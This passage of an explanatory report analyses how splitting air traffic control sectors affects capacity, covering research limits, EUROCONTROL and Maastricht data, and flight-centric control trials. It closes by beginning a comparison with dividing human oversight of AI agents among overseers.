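- **Minimum time in the sector.** Every flight must stay long enough for the coordination to be worthwhile and for the team to manage conflicts. Their illustration is "say two minutes".
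- **Minimum distance.** Each route must lie far enough inside the sector for the team to handle conflicts without its neighbours. Their illustration is "say ten nautical miles".
- **No re-entry.** No flight may enter the same sector twice, which would mean extra handoffs.

At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 15 miles in two minutes. A ten-mile margin on each side of a single route requires a sector at least 20 miles wide. The two-minute and ten-mile figures are illustrative and were not measured. Flener and Pearson are computer scientists, and they left it to experts in air traffic management to judge whether the figures are realistic. *Propagators and Violation Functions for Geometric and Workload Constraints* (Flener and Pearson, 2014) analyses the same constraints mathematically and repeats both figures, again as illustrations.

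The methods of Delahaye and colleagues (1998) and Tran Dac and colleagues (2005) required aircraft to spend a minimum time in each sector, kept route crossings a minimum distance from sector boundaries, and did not let aircraft re-enter a sector, but their designers tested them on artificial or random traffic. Martinez and colleagues (2007) and Drew (2009) instead limited each sector's workload and set no minimum time. With only a workload limit, a program could accept a tiny sector because few aircraft are in it at once.

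Sedov, Polishchuk and Josefsson, in *Towards Simplified Optimal Sector Splitting*, required sectors to be convex, with no indentations, so that a flight on a straight path could not re-enter a sector after leaving it. Splitting a convex sector into two convex ones requires a straight cut. They also ruled out any cut that runs along a flight's path, since two teams would then share control of the aircraft.

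Sedov and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, some straight cut always gives the two new sectors the same peak and the same average number of aircraft. The proof does not guarantee that the cut avoids crossing points, though they suggest adding a minimum distance between flights and the boundary. They tested the method on traffic over Sweden, where controllers rarely need complex manoeuvres to resolve conflicts. In busier airspace, the cut that balances the traffic could pass through a crossing point, where one team most needs control of both aircraft.

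Some programs use penalties instead of fixed limits. Kostitsyna and Mitchell (2013), in *Local Redesigning of Airspace Sectors*, built one that shifts existing boundaries a little at a time. By default, it penalises a sector if flights stay less than 300 seconds, and the penalty doubles when the stay is half as long. Crossings and airports should be at least 0.4 of a degree of latitude or longitude from the boundary, which is 24 nautical miles measured north to south. (The paper prints the unit as seconds of arc, but that would be about 12 metres.)

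In tests on synthetic traffic, Kostitsyna and Mitchell found that the sectors with the best-balanced traffic had shorter minimum stays for aircraft and route crossings closer to their boundaries. Designers who want to give every team the same number of aircraft may therefore have to accept more conflicts near boundaries.

### Existing sectors and official guidance

Real sectors do not always meet these limits. Kostitsyna and Mitchell used their program to redesign the sectors of the Kansas City centre, based on 36 hours of recorded traffic. Before the redesign, the shortest stay in the worst sector was 42 seconds, during which an aircraft at 450 knots flies about 5 miles. The closest crossing or airport was 0.08 degrees from a boundary, or at most 5 miles. After the redesign, the shortest stay was 125.5 seconds, still far below the program's target of 300. The largest estimated delay in any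 sector fell from 20.4 to 15.3 minutes, but controllers did not try out the new boundaries.

A 42-second stay may cause little trouble if the flight only clips a corner of the sector and needs no instructions. A point-out may even spare the team the handoff. The Kansas City figure is therefore evidence that controllers work sectors where some flights stay only briefly, but not that they could manage if most flights did.

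Hand-drawn sectors may also be better than they look. In *Analysis of Different Cost Functions in the Geosect Airspace Partitioning Tool*, Wong compared the 29 upper sectors of the Cleveland centre with 30 drawn by a computer program. The program kept boundaries away from major airports, restricted areas and places where main flows cross. It also avoided points where four sectors meet and boundaries that cross a flow at a shallow angle, because either can leave controllers unsure which team should receive a flight.

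Some of the computer-drawn versions had a lower peak workload or a more even spread of work, but the existing sectors had the lowest average workload, the highest average capacity and the least delay in simulation. Wong pointed out that experienced designers had drawn the existing sectors and routes together, and that the test traffic followed those routes. He also calculated capacity with the Monitor Alert rule, which gives a higher capacity to sectors where aircraft stay longer. The program kept dividing the airspace until it reached the number of sectors the user had asked for. Wong noted that this stopping rule alone could produce small sectors, and suggested that a later version use some other criterion.

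Official guidance is mostly qualitative. Workshop slides from ICAO (2016) advise designers to avoid crossings too close to a boundary and not to place boundaries along the centre lines of routes. They also recommend keeping each holding area, where aircraft circle while they wait, in a single sector. ICAO (2013) gave European designers much the same advice, and neither set of advice includes a minimum distance.

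The CAA's *Airspace design principles*, the British version of a European regulation, also sets no minimum for a sector's size or for how long aircraft stay in it. It requires designers to start with the routes or traffic flows and to make sectors that centres can combine in different ways as demand changes. Archer's doctoral dissertation, *A Performance-based Framework for Guiding Enroute Air Traffic Control Sector Design*, argues that nobody knows how to design a sector for a given level of performance and that designers have always worked "in an artistic fashion". That may be too harsh on the designers whose sectors did well in Wong's test, but it helps explain why there is no agreed minimum.

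The table shows where each figure comes from and what it would mean for the size of a sector, at 450 knots.

| Limit | Status | Sector size it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 miles from the boundary without coordination | FAA rule for controllers | Over 5 miles wide, or the team has no room to act alone |
| Two minutes in the sector | Illustration in research | 15 miles long |
| Ten miles from a route to the boundary | Illustration in research | 20 miles wide |
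| 300 seconds in the sector | Default setting in a design program | 37.5 miles long |
| About three minutes to resolve a conflict by a turn | Calculated from 1977 task times | 21 to 23 miles long |
| 42 seconds in the sector | Shortest stay in existing Kansas City sectors | About 5 miles along the flight's path |

The only rule in the table concerns where controllers may put aircraft, and a sector can be much narrower than 20 miles without breaking it. The only figure from recorded traffic shows how briefly an aircraft can stay in a working sector, so it can't be used as a recommended minimum.

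The assumed minimum times in each sector would stop repeated splitting earlier than the workload model does. In the worked example, aircraft need 872 seconds to cross the block. If every flight had to spend at least two minutes in each sector, managers could split the block across the flow into at most seven sectors. A three-minute minimum would allow four, and the 300-second setting only two. The workload model still shows a gain from adding an eighth sector, although each flight would then spend only 109 seconds in each sector.

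## European evidence on opening more sectors

By the early 2000s, European planners were worried about dividing airspace too finely. EUROCONTROL (2003), in its *Manual for Airspace Planning*, described extra sectors as the classic remedy when controllers have too much work, but called further division "a finite strategy". It argued that past some point other problems outweigh the benefit of a smaller sector, and that even before then capacity rises more slowly than the number of sectors. The most detailed European records come from EUROCONTROL's centre at Maastricht in the Netherlands, and include a case in which seven sectors handled less traffic on average than six.

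### EUROCONTROL's reasons

When EUROCONTROL published the manual, the region had more than 400 sectors in over 50 centres, and traffic was growing by 4 to 5% a year. The agency illustrated diminishing returns with a curve of aircraft per hour against the number of sectors, reprinted from a British report by Mandal and Overend on Europe's expected capacity shortfall between 2000 and 2015. It did not say where any real centre stood on the curve.

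EUROCONTROL still saw room for more sectors outside the busy core of the network, and in upper airspace, where a centre can add a layer. It saw little room in the core, where radio frequencies were scarce, coordination added to workload, aircraft crossed small sectors too quickly, and the routes in lower airspace near large airports were complex. A shortage of frequencies prevents a new sector from opening, while the other problems reduce the capacity it adds.

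The manual says a sector should be small enough for one specialised job, with many aircraft entering but each staying only briefly, so that few are present at once. It should also be big enough for the team to foresee and resolve conflicts with little coordination, turn aircraft, offer direct routes and set up holding patterns. EUROCONTROL credited big sectors with flexibility and better anticipation, and small ones with productivity and the efficiency of specialisation. It left the best size to case-by-case analysis.

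It wanted planners in the core area to raise the capacity of each sector instead. They could do this by giving a sector fewer routes, keeping arrivals and departures apart, and moving or removing crossing points. These changes also have a drawback, since some flights then take longer routes or fly at less efficient heights.

### How CAPAN estimates a sector's capacity

EUROCONTROL estimates sector capacity with CAPAN (ATC Capacity Analyser), a method that simulates traffic and sectors on a computer, so planners can use it to examine a split before any controller has to work it.

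The analysts start with a sample of flights that represents typical traffic in the area. They add the routes, sector boundaries, separation rules and data on how each type of aircraft climbs, cruises and descends. According to Russo, at least two working controllers from each unit help set the procedures and task list, and check that the simulated flights behave like real ones.

A simulator then runs a day's traffic faster than real time. Whenever an aircraft enters or leaves a sector, requests a new level or comes into conflict with another, the program records the resulting tasks. Each task has a preset length in seconds, and the program assigns it to the radar controller, the planning controller or both. The analysts repeat the run several times with random changes to entry times and aircraft performance, then average the results so that they don't depend on the peculiarities of a single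 day.

CAPAN adds up each controller's task time for every hour and compares it with a limit of 42 minutes, or 70% of the hour. EUROCONTROL set that limit by adjusting the simulated events alongside real-time exercises with controllers, so it suits only CAPAN's list of tasks.

*Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) describes two ways of turning these workloads into a capacity. In the peak method, analysts take the hour with the most work and add or remove flights, keeping the same mix of traffic, until the controller's tasks fill 42 minutes, or 70% of the hour. The capacity is the number of flights that then enter the sector in that hour. In the regression method, they plot workload against the number of entries for periods throughout the day and fit a parabola, which can bend upwards as conflicts multiply. The capacity is the number of entries at which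 the curve reaches 70%.

Both methods give a throughput, in entries per hour, while the American models described above give an occupancy.

### Why a combination of sectors needs its own figure

Maastricht controls upper airspace over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. Its airspace consists of small blocks that supervisors combine into sectors. The Brussels group, for example, has four areas, each usually with a high and a low block. Four teams can staff these eight blocks by dividing the west by height, with one team taking both high blocks and another taking both low blocks. In the east, each of the other two teams takes both blocks of one area.

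Adding up the capacities of the blocks would count some flights twice. A team that takes two blocks saves a handoff for each flight that crosses both, but it must handle all the conflicts in both. The net effect depends on which blocks the team combines, so each combination needs its own estimate.

The simplified workload formula in the paper by Flynn and colleagues can show the size of the error. It allows 43 seconds of routine work for each flight, 15 seconds for each climb or descent, 70 seconds for each conflict between aircraft on crossing routes, and 10 seconds for each conflict between aircraft on the same or opposite tracks. If 40 flights enter a sector in an hour, half of them change level, and seven crossing conflicts occur, the work comes to 1,720 + 300 + 490 = 2,510 seconds, or just under 42 minutes.

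The next table shows two ways to divide this imaginary sector, assuming that conflicts grow with the square of the traffic and that conflicts and level changes are spread evenly through the airspace.

| Sectors | Cuts across the flow: capacity of each sector | Cuts across the flow: whole airspace | Cuts along the flow: capacity of each sector | Cuts along the flow: whole airspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
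| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 70 |
| 4 | 52 | 52 | 29 | 117 |

With one cut across the flow, adding the two sectors' capacities would give 94 flights an hour, double the true total of 47. The second team adds only 7 flights an hour, and the third and fourth add fewer than 3 each. However many teams the centre adds by cutting across the flow, the airspace cannot take more than 58 flights an hour, because at that point routine work alone fills 42 minutes of each hour.

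Splitting sectors along the traffic flow works far better. The second controller team adds 30 flights and the next two add about 23 each, so returns still diminish, but slowly.

The formula probably exaggerates the difference, because its 43 seconds of routine work, like Schmidt's figures, may include some monitoring time that falls as flights spend less time in each sector.

A centre can also gain capacity without adding teams by choosing better sector combinations. *More efficient airspace management*, from Europe's air traffic modernisation programme SESAR, describes the programme's tool for grouping and ungrouping sectors as demand changes. Supervisors use it to plan the day's sectors and staff.

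### How far the capacity estimates disagree

Flynn and colleagues thought the regression method was too generous because it gives easy and difficult traffic equal weight, while controllers have to be ready for the difficult traffic. In one Maastricht sector, workloads between 50 and 55% occurred with 29 to 51 flights.

They tried two corrections, which they called pessimistic. One drops every point below the fitted curve, where a given number of flights made less work than average, and fits a new curve to the rest. The other keeps only the three lowest traffic counts at each level of workload, which selects the hours when each flight made the most work. They suggested averaging the two results.

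They tested the methods on 14 Maastricht sectors with the traffic of 4 July 2001. For 12 of these, they also listed the capacity that the centre had declared to EUROCONTROL's traffic managers. The table gives averages calculated from their results for those 12 sectors.

| Method | Mean capacity (entries per hour) | Mean difference from declared capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 47.3 | 5.3 |
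| Average of the two pessimistic corrections | 43.7 | 3.5 |
| Peak hour | 43.4 | 3.1 |
| Declared by the centre | 42.2 | – |

The corrections bring the regression closer to the declared figures, but the existing peak method was already slightly closer. The declared figures are a centre's judgment and may be cautious, so a close match doesn't prove that an estimate is right.

For a single sector the disagreement can be much larger. Sector EDYCOHI had a declared capacity of 33 flights an hour. The peak method and the regression in the original CAPAN study both gave 42. When Flynn and colleagues repeated the regression with points supplied by the CAPAN team, they got 49, and the simplified formula gave 54.

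Errors in capacity estimates matter for splitting because the gain from a split is the difference between two estimates. In a split along the flow, an error of five flights in each new sector becomes an error of ten in the total. Regression is also likely to overstate the gain. The CAPAN team found that it may overestimate capacity when a sector has little work during the simulated day, and a newly split sector starts with only part of the old sector's traffic. The fitted curve then has to extend well beyond the data to reach 70% workload.

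### Maastricht's open sectors, minute by minute

Using records of real operations avoids the problem of choosing task times. In *ACC Capacity, Cost and Overload Avoidance Trade-Offs*, Wangnick, who works at the Maastricht centre, used its records of which sectors were open in each minute since 2011 and which flights were in them.

Maastricht has three sector groups, Brussels, Deco and Hannover, and staffs them largely independently. Two controllers work each open sector. Supervisors plan the day's sectors from forecast traffic and adjust them about every half hour. Most of the time each group has four sectors open, though Deco often runs with three and Brussels with five.

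The average number of aircraft per sector was highest when a group had two sectors open. With more sectors open, the group held more aircraft in total, but each sector held fewer, and each added sector brought a smaller gain. Deco, the group with the largest airspace, handled the most aircraft per sector, and Brussels was the most constrained.

A group runs as a single sector mostly at night, when there isn't enough traffic to fill it, so the peak at two sectors doesn't mean that two teams can handle more than twice as much traffic as one. Like the American peak counts, these averages reflect demand as well as capacity, since supervisors choose the number of sectors to suit the traffic. But if supervisors keep sectors well filled, they will open another one roughly when the existing teams reach their limits, so the averages should still follow capacity fairly well.

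In 2017 the Brussels group temporarily tried a seventh sector by adding a third layer in its eastern part. The group's average occupancy was lower than with six sectors. This is the only reported case of negative returns from a real split in the evidence gathered here.

When a group goes from six sectors to seven, its total capacity falls if the average per sector drops by more than a seventh, or about 14%. For instance, six sectors with 8 aircraft each hold 48, so seven sectors need nearly 7 each to match that. When a group goes from two sectors to three, the average can drop by a third before the total falls. The same percentage drop per sector can therefore reduce the total after a late split but not after an early one.

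Wangnick concluded that in the densest airspace, dividing the work among more teams was reaching the limits of current methods. That is reasonable, but other explanations are possible. Supervisors may have opened the seventh sector when storms or military activity made traffic harder to handle, rather than when there was more of it. Traffic managers may have held flights back on the same days. The experiment was also temporary, and controllers may have needed more practice with the new layout. Separating these explanations would require comparing hours with similar demand and weather.

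A third layer worked well in the Deco group, where a five-sector layout with an extra layer in the western part raised average occupancy above 50 aircraft in 2019. That was more than 10 per sector, compared with an average of 9.3 across Maastricht in the first seven months of the year. Deco had more room than the most constrained group, where the same kind of split failed. This fits EUROCONTROL's 2003 view that new layers could still help in some places, but it also shows that upper airspace can run out of room.

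Wangnick went further and argued that a lack of staff was no longer the main cause of delay in such airspace at the busiest moments. His evidence for this is weaker because the study did not examine delays. A lack of staff can also cause delay at other times of day, or in sector groups that could usefully be split further.

### Small gains per sector

Between 2017 and 2019, the average number of aircraft per open sector at Maastricht rose from 8.3 to 9.3. For any fixed number of open sectors, the average rose by less than one aircraft, and with four sectors open it fell slightly. The overall average rose because supervisors could more often open only two or three sectors, which are larger and hold more aircraft each.

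Suppose, as an invented example, that sectors average 10.5 aircraft when two are open and 7.8 when four are open, and that two-sector layouts account for 20% of sector-hours. The overall average is 8.3. If the two averages change to 11.2 and 7.7 and the two-sector share grows to 45%, the overall average rises to 9.3.

A small increase in the traffic one team can handle may save a centre many sector-hours, because it lets the centre postpone the next split. Because of diminishing returns, that split would have added less capacity than any before it. Wangnick recommended raising each team's capacity through further automation. EUROCONTROL had given similar advice in 2003, but concentrated on simpler routes.

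### Random traffic and the size of the safety margin

Maastricht's sectors held about 9 aircraft on average, but the limits supervisors used to decide when to split them were nearly twice as high. Wangnick concluded that most of this gap was not wasted capacity. In most sectors, the number of aircraft present roughly followed a Poisson distribution, as it would if aircraft arrived independently at a steady average rate. Traffic managers control that rate, but the number still varies because take-off times slip, aircraft climb at different speeds and upstream controllers change flights' routes.

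If the number of aircraft in a sector follows a Poisson distribution, the average has to stay well below the limit to keep overloads rare. With a limit of 18 aircraft and an average of 9, the sector exceeds its limit 0.24% of the time, or about 9 seconds an hour. With an average of 12, it exceeds the limit for more than 2 minutes an hour, and with an average of 15, for 11 minutes.

This is a drawback of splitting that the workload equations largely leave out. Small numbers fluctuate more in proportion to their size, so a small sector needs a proportionally larger margin between its average traffic and its limit. Suppose a centre splits the sector with a limit of 18 into two sectors with limits of 12. The total limit rises by a third, from 18 to 24. But each new sector can average only 5.1 aircraft if it is to exceed its limit no more than 0.24% of the time. Together they average 10.2, which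 is 13% more than the undivided sector. More than half of the apparent gain is lost, even before counting the teams' extra phone calls.

The calculation derives from Wangnick's finding and assumes a perfect Poisson distribution. Some of his sectors fitted it less well, and the three night sectors did not fit it at all. The capacity a centre must give up also depends on how often it will tolerate an overload. In one sector he examined closely, average occupancy over a minute exceeded the lower of the centre's two limits, which it regards as sustainable, 0.30% of the time. Counting every flight that appeared during the minute raised this to 1.3%. More punctual departures would make traffic less random and reduce the margin every sector needs, which would benefit small sectors most.

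### Controllers per sector and aircraft per controller

An open sector at Maastricht needs about 3.3 controllers on duty over the day, although only two work it at any moment. Staffing therefore grows linearly with the number of sectors, while the traffic handled grows more and more slowly. Wangnick described the resulting cost of capacity as seemingly exponential. The cost clearly rises, but "exponential" may be too precise, since a group has only about seven possible staffing levels and several rising curves would fit so few points. In the example airspace above, with the workload values that American researchers fitted in 2007, the first split would require 0.7 of a controller for each extra aircraft, and adding the last four teams would require about 3.

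EUROCONTROL's yearly benchmarking compares centres by the flight-hours they handle for each hour a controller is on duty. This equals the average number of aircraft per open sector divided by the number of controllers on duty per open sector. In the 2017 report, as Wangnick cites it, Maastricht averaged 8.4 aircraft per sector, up to twice as many as centres with similar staffing. With 3.3 controllers per sector, not counting supervisors, that is about 2.5 flight-hours per controller-hour. A centre with the same staffing and half as many aircraft per sector would handle about 1.3.

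These comparisons provide little evidence about whether the less productive centre should open more or fewer sectors. That centre may have small or complicated airspace, or too little traffic to fill its sectors. The benchmarking analysts thought unmeasured differences in methods, flexibility, culture and management might explain part of the gap. A centre that opens an extra sector early to avoid delays will also look less productive by this measure, even if airlines benefit. For this reason, EUROCONTROL's wider measure of cost-effectiveness adds the cost of delays to the cost of providing the service.

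### Larger centres and merged providers

Opening a seventh sector in the same airspace means dividing it into smaller sectors, whereas a centre that takes over the airspace, controllers and traffic of a neighbour of equal size can keep its sectors as they are. If nothing else changed, it would handle twice the traffic with twice the staff, and the diminishing returns within each sector group would stay the same.

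A merger can save money by sharing fixed costs, but at Maastricht the fixed cost of supervision is small. Supervisors work about 40 hours a day in total, or roughly two people at a time, however many sectors are open. With four sectors open in each of the three groups, about 40 controllers are on duty, so supervisors add only 5% to that number.

Savings may also be possible on night shifts. Each Maastricht controller is licensed for one sector group, so the centre needs a separate team for each group at night, when it has more capacity than the traffic requires. A larger organisation would still have that surplus unless its controllers trained to qualify on each other's airspace. Wangnick's costs exclude equipment, office work and support staff, which would probably matter more in a merger.

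## Dividing traffic by direction, altitude or flight

How much capacity a new sector adds depends on where its boundary runs. Designers can draw it across the main flow of traffic, along the flow, or between two altitude layers. European researchers are also testing a method that divides flights among controller teams instead of dividing the airspace.

### One block cut three ways

Splitting a sector across the traffic flow shortens the time each flight spends in a sector and adds a handoff, while splitting it along the flow does neither. Splitting it by altitude adds a handoff only for flights that climb or descend from one layer to the other.

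The table shows the throughput of the whole block in the worked example, in flights per hour, calculated with Welch's equations. It uses both Welch's handoff time of 3.2 seconds and the 14 seconds from the stopwatch study. In the last two columns, half of the flights climb or descend from one layer to the other and spend equal time in each.

| Cut | All flights level, 3.2 seconds | All flights level, 14 seconds | Half change layers, 3.2 seconds | Half change layers, 14 seconds |
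|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one team) | 81 | 64 | 71 | 58 |
| Across the flow | 131 | 93 | 119 | 86 |
| Along the flow | 139 | 115 | 126 | 105 |
| By altitude | 139 | 115 | 122 | 95 |

Cutting a sector across the flow, along it or by altitude halves the volume of each sector, so the gains differ only because of handoffs. If a handoff takes 3.2 seconds, the second team adds 50 level flights an hour with a cut across the flow and 58 with a cut along it. If it takes 14 seconds, the gains are 29 and 51. A cut by altitude does as well as a cut along the flow when all traffic is level, but no better than a cut across it when every flight changes layers.

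Splitting a sector along the flow may have an advantage that the equations leave out, because the boundary can keep opposing streams apart. Welch and colleagues based their closing speed of 440 knots on two opposing streams flying at 550 knots, with 72% of the aircraft in one stream and 28% in the other. About 40% of pairs then fly in opposite directions and close at 1,100 knots, while the other pairs do not close at all. If each stream has its own sector, the only conflicts left are between aircraft flying the same way at different speeds. Without any conflict work, a square sector in the 2007 model would hold about 19 aircraft instead of 13. The real gain would be much smaller, because aircraft overtake one another and cruising rules already put eastbound and westbound traffic at alternate levels in most airspace.

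No boundary can separate two streams of traffic that cross. A boundary drawn along one stream cuts across the other, so flights in the second stream need an extra handoff.

Splitting sectors by altitude suits high airspace, where most flights are level. But each new layer leaves controllers fewer altitudes for resolving conflicts. At Maastricht, a third layer worked well in the Deco group but not in the Brussels group.

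### Why busy sectors are long

Many high-capacity American sectors are roughly rectangular, and some are four times as long as they are wide. In the 2007 model, a square sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles that is 10,000 feet deep holds about 13 aircraft. With the same volume and depth, a sector four times as long as it is wide holds about 16.

The square sector measures 78 nautical miles on each side, and the long one measures 156 by 39. At 550 knots, a flight crosses the square in 8.5 minutes and flies the length of the long sector in 17. The long sector's team therefore handles half as many handoffs per hour for the same number of aircraft.

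The long sector passes about 55 flights an hour, against 89 for the square one, because it is half as wide. A fair comparison uses the same airspace and the same number of teams. Four square sectors, arranged two by two, fill a block 156 miles on a side and pass about 179 flights an hour. Four long sectors side by side fill the same block and pass about 221, nearly a quarter more.

This advantage depends on how long a handoff takes. With the values Welch fitted in 2015, the square sector holds 18.5 aircraft and the long one 19.7, a difference of only 6%. Designers stretch sectors to reduce handoff work, which is mild evidence that handoffs take longer than 3.2 seconds, though the designers may also be following the routes.

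A long sector also works well only if traffic flows along its length. If storms sent flights across its width, each would leave after just over four minutes, and by the 2007 values the sector would hold about 9 aircraft instead of 16.

### Tube-shaped sectors

In 2004 Yousefi, Donohue and Sherry proposed a network of long, narrow, tube-shaped sectors connecting congested pairs of cities. Under Welch's equations, one team could handle at most about 28 level aircraft in a very long tube, where only recurring work is left. That is over 50% more than the ceiling of 18 in the old Monitor Alert table. If every aircraft changed altitude by more than 2,000 feet, the limit would be just under 20.

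The figure of 28 is the number of aircraft in the tube at one time, and a tube of realistic length would hold fewer. With the 2015 values, a tube 1,000 nautical miles long, 20 wide and 10,000 feet deep would hold about 25 aircraft flying at 450 knots, while one only 100 miles long would hold about 15. But each flight would spend more than two hours in the longer tube, so its single team could accept only 11 flights an hour, compared with 67 in the shorter one.

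Ten of the shorter sectors placed end to end would cover the same 1,000 miles and carry 67 flights an hour with ten teams. Six long tubes could carry the same flow with six teams, but each tube would need its own airspace. Tubes therefore need fewer controllers but more airspace, which is scarce around busy cities.

### Giving teams flights instead of airspace

In flight-centric control, which some researchers call sectorless control, several teams share one large area, and each team is responsible for particular flights from entry to exit. This gives teams the benefit of long transit times without separate airspace for each. *25 years of Flight Centric ATC research* (Finck, Weber and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a paper published in 2001.

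The method removes every handoff inside the area, leaving only those at its outer edge. Each flight in effect has a sector that follows its own path, whatever its direction.

Conflicts remain because the same aircraft still fly through the same space. If flights are assigned at random to two teams, about half of all conflicts are between flights held by different teams. The proportion rises to 80% with five teams and 88% with eight.

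The next table compares this with eight sectors placed end to end in the worked example's block. The figures are total occupancies, calculated by extending Welch's equations. In two rows, a conflict involving two teams is assumed to take twice as much team time as one handled by a single team, as the Atlanta task times suggested.

| Arrangement of eight teams | 3.2-second handoff | 14-second handoff |
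|---|---|---|
| Sectors end to end, every conflict handled by one team | 70 | 36 |
| Sectors end to end, every conflict between two teams | 56 | 33 |
| Flight-centric, every conflict handled by one team | 89 | 80 |
| Flight-centric, 88% of conflicts between two teams | 71 | 65 |

Flight-centric control does better than the row of sectors in every like-for-like comparison, and by much more if handoffs are slow. Side-by-side sectors would do almost as well as the third row, but only for one-way traffic.

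The calculation's weak point is its assumption that recurring work takes the same time in both systems. A sector team sees all its flights in one place and learns how traffic usually behaves there. A flight-centric team may have flights hundreds of miles apart, and it has to watch the traffic around each of them, most of which other teams control. By the 3.2-second figures, recurring work per flight would have to more than double to erase the flight-centric teams' advantage over the sectors in the second row. The simulations have not measured whether it rises that much.

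Sharing flights also reduces the safety margin that teams need for random peaks in traffic. In the earlier example, two sectors, each with a limit of 12 aircraft, could average only 10.2 between them. If the two teams shared a single pool of flights and always divided it evenly, their joint limit would be 24 and they could average 13.2, or 29% more, at the same risk of overload. A real centre would gain less because it has to assign flights before they arrive.

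### Who resolves a conflict between teams

The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which has led much of the research, tried to use fixed priority rules to determine which controller must act in a conflict, so that the two controllers need not discuss it. DLR's *The Sectorless ATM Concept* describes a system that combines these rules with a separate radar display for each aircraft under a controller's control and software that warns of conflicts early. The software also suggests manoeuvres and lets the controller test one before giving the instruction.

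DLR researchers proposed starting from the right-of-way rules that pilots use. Under one of these rules, an overtaking aircraft keeps clear of the one ahead. The rules save a call between controllers only if each trusts the other to act in time. The second controller still has to check, and may have to step in if the first doesn't act.

### Simulations in Germany and Spain

DLR and DFS, the German air traffic control provider, began studying the idea together in 2009. Eight working DFS controllers took part in a simulation of German upper airspace at the end of 2010 (DLR, 2011). DLR's *FCA* reports that in the trials of 2010 to 2012, radio traffic and coordination fell significantly and controllers could manage up to six aircraft at once, but they had trouble keeping an overall picture of the traffic.

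Six aircraft is more than it may seem, because two people share a sector's traffic and it is often light. On Germany's busiest day of 2008, controllers handled an average of 1.77 flight-hours for each hour at a working position, so controllers who averaged three aircraft throughout a shift would be much more productive. But six was a peak in a simulation, so dividing it by 1.77 would greatly exaggerate the gain.

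*Feasibility and Benefits of Implementing Flight Centric ATC* (Gil, Vidaller and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 simulation of the southern part of the Madrid centre's airspace. Twelve licensed controllers worked seven situations, including a loss of communications and an emergency descent, once with ordinary sectors and once with flight-centric control above 36,500 feet. Both runs of each situation used the same traffic, based on real flights from July and August 2019.

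In the test, a new role, the allocator, assigned each flight to a team between 20 and 5 minutes before it entered the area, based on its heading on entry. With two teams, one might take headings from 0 to 119 degrees and the other the rest, with the dividing lines chosen to balance the number of flights.

The controllers resolved all the conflicts, but many involved flights on different frequencies under different teams. These took more coordination and time, and the participants thought safety suffered. They were not always willing to trust another controller's solution and wanted clear rules, including legal ones, about who was responsible.

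Dividing flights by heading probably made this worse. Flights on similar headings rarely cross, so each team had few conflicts among its own flights, while crossing flights tended to belong to different teams. The participants suggested other criteria, such as predicted conflicts, workload or the point where a flight leaves the area. Grouping flights that are likely to conflict would put more of those pairs under one team. The same choice arises when assigning AI agents to overseers.

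Gil and colleagues also calculated staffing for every day of July and August 2019. Flight-centric control needed fewer controller hours each day, even counting the allocator as an extra person. Yet the simulation did not show a significant fall in workload. Both results can hold if flight-centric control saves hours by spreading flights more evenly and closing positions that would otherwise be underused, rather than by making each flight easier to handle.

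Flight times stayed about as predictable as before, and the fuel results were inconclusive. The participants had only three days of training and did not know the airspace well, which may have made the new method perform worse. Gil and colleagues still judged it feasible in Spanish upper airspace, but recommended starting it at a higher altitude and simplifying the routes to reduce crossings. Both changes also make sectors easier to control, so the method looks better suited to reducing the number of controllers needed in moderate traffic than to relieving the most crowded airspace.

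### Later tests and current use

DLR (2019) reports tests with the Hungarian provider HungaroControl in which a central system distributed aircraft among controllers regardless of the aircraft's position. *Validation of the Flight Centric ATC Concept using Hungary as an Example*, which covers a later campaign there, claims that fewer controllers can handle the same number of aircraft. In *Performance Review of Non-Nominal Scenarios in a Validation Exercise*, Capiot, Martins and Weber examined how early participants in the Hungarian tests detected conflicts, and how they resolved them, during emergency descents, radio failures and thunderstorms.

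The largest change of airspace was tested in a simulation in November 2024, when DLR and the Ukrainian provider UkSATSE merged 21 sectors from four centres, all above 27,500 feet, into one area. Two groups of five Ukrainian controllers worked it in normal conditions and in simulated bad weather, with software to filter the traffic display, test manoeuvres and suggest solutions. The researchers recorded data including fuel use, conflicts and flight times, but DLR's account does not give the results.

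*Flight Centric ATC Project*, a progress report in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, covers the period to December 2024 and also has no results. It lists a second exercise for March and April 2025. Warwick's *Rethinking Europe's Airspace Around Flight-Centric ATC* reports that simulations in the European programme have shown potential to increase capacity and reduce workload.

Finck, Weber and Korn (2025), in *Flight Centric ATC*, calculated how many controllers a single flight-centric area covering Europe would have needed on 5 July 2019, one of the busiest days in European aviation. They assigned flights according to workload, found that this took fewer controllers than the sectors required that day, and converted the reduction into money saved. They did not run a trial, and they compared a planned allocation with a real day's operations, so some of the saving may come from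 better planning rather than from removing sectors.

No centre is known to use flight-centric control for live traffic. According to DLR, the concept has not yet reached level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which requires a prototype demonstration in realistic conditions. The current project, which runs from 2023 to 2026, aims to reach that level for airspace of medium complexity.

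According to CORDIS's *Flight-centric air traffic management for a busy sky*, the project also has to validate switching between sector-based and flight-centric control, opening and closing positions, and a fallback for system failures. In the Spanish test, switching and opening positions worked but took so many manual steps that controllers briefly lost track of some traffic. The project must also find a way to use the limited supply of radio frequencies when a team's flights are spread across a continent.

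## How the work of overseeing AI agents divides

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages or changing records. One person can run several at once, but their time limits how many, just as a sector team's time limits how many aircraft it can handle. Agents have no position in the sky, so an organisation has to decide how to divide the work among overseers. It can assign each overseer particular agents, files, customers or types of decision. Assigning whole agents resembles flight-centric control, in which each controller is responsible for particular flights, more than it resembles control by sector.

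Each part of a controller's workload has a counterpart in this work.

| Controller's work | Overseer's work | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring work | Checking an agent's progress and reviewing its results | Number of agents |
| Conflicts | Sorting out clashes between agents over files, records or goals | Number of pairs of agents that share something |
| Handoffs | Passing a running task to another person | Number of people each task passes through |
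| Coordination | Agreeing with other overseers about agents whose work overlaps | Number of such pairs under different overseers |

### Checking each agent

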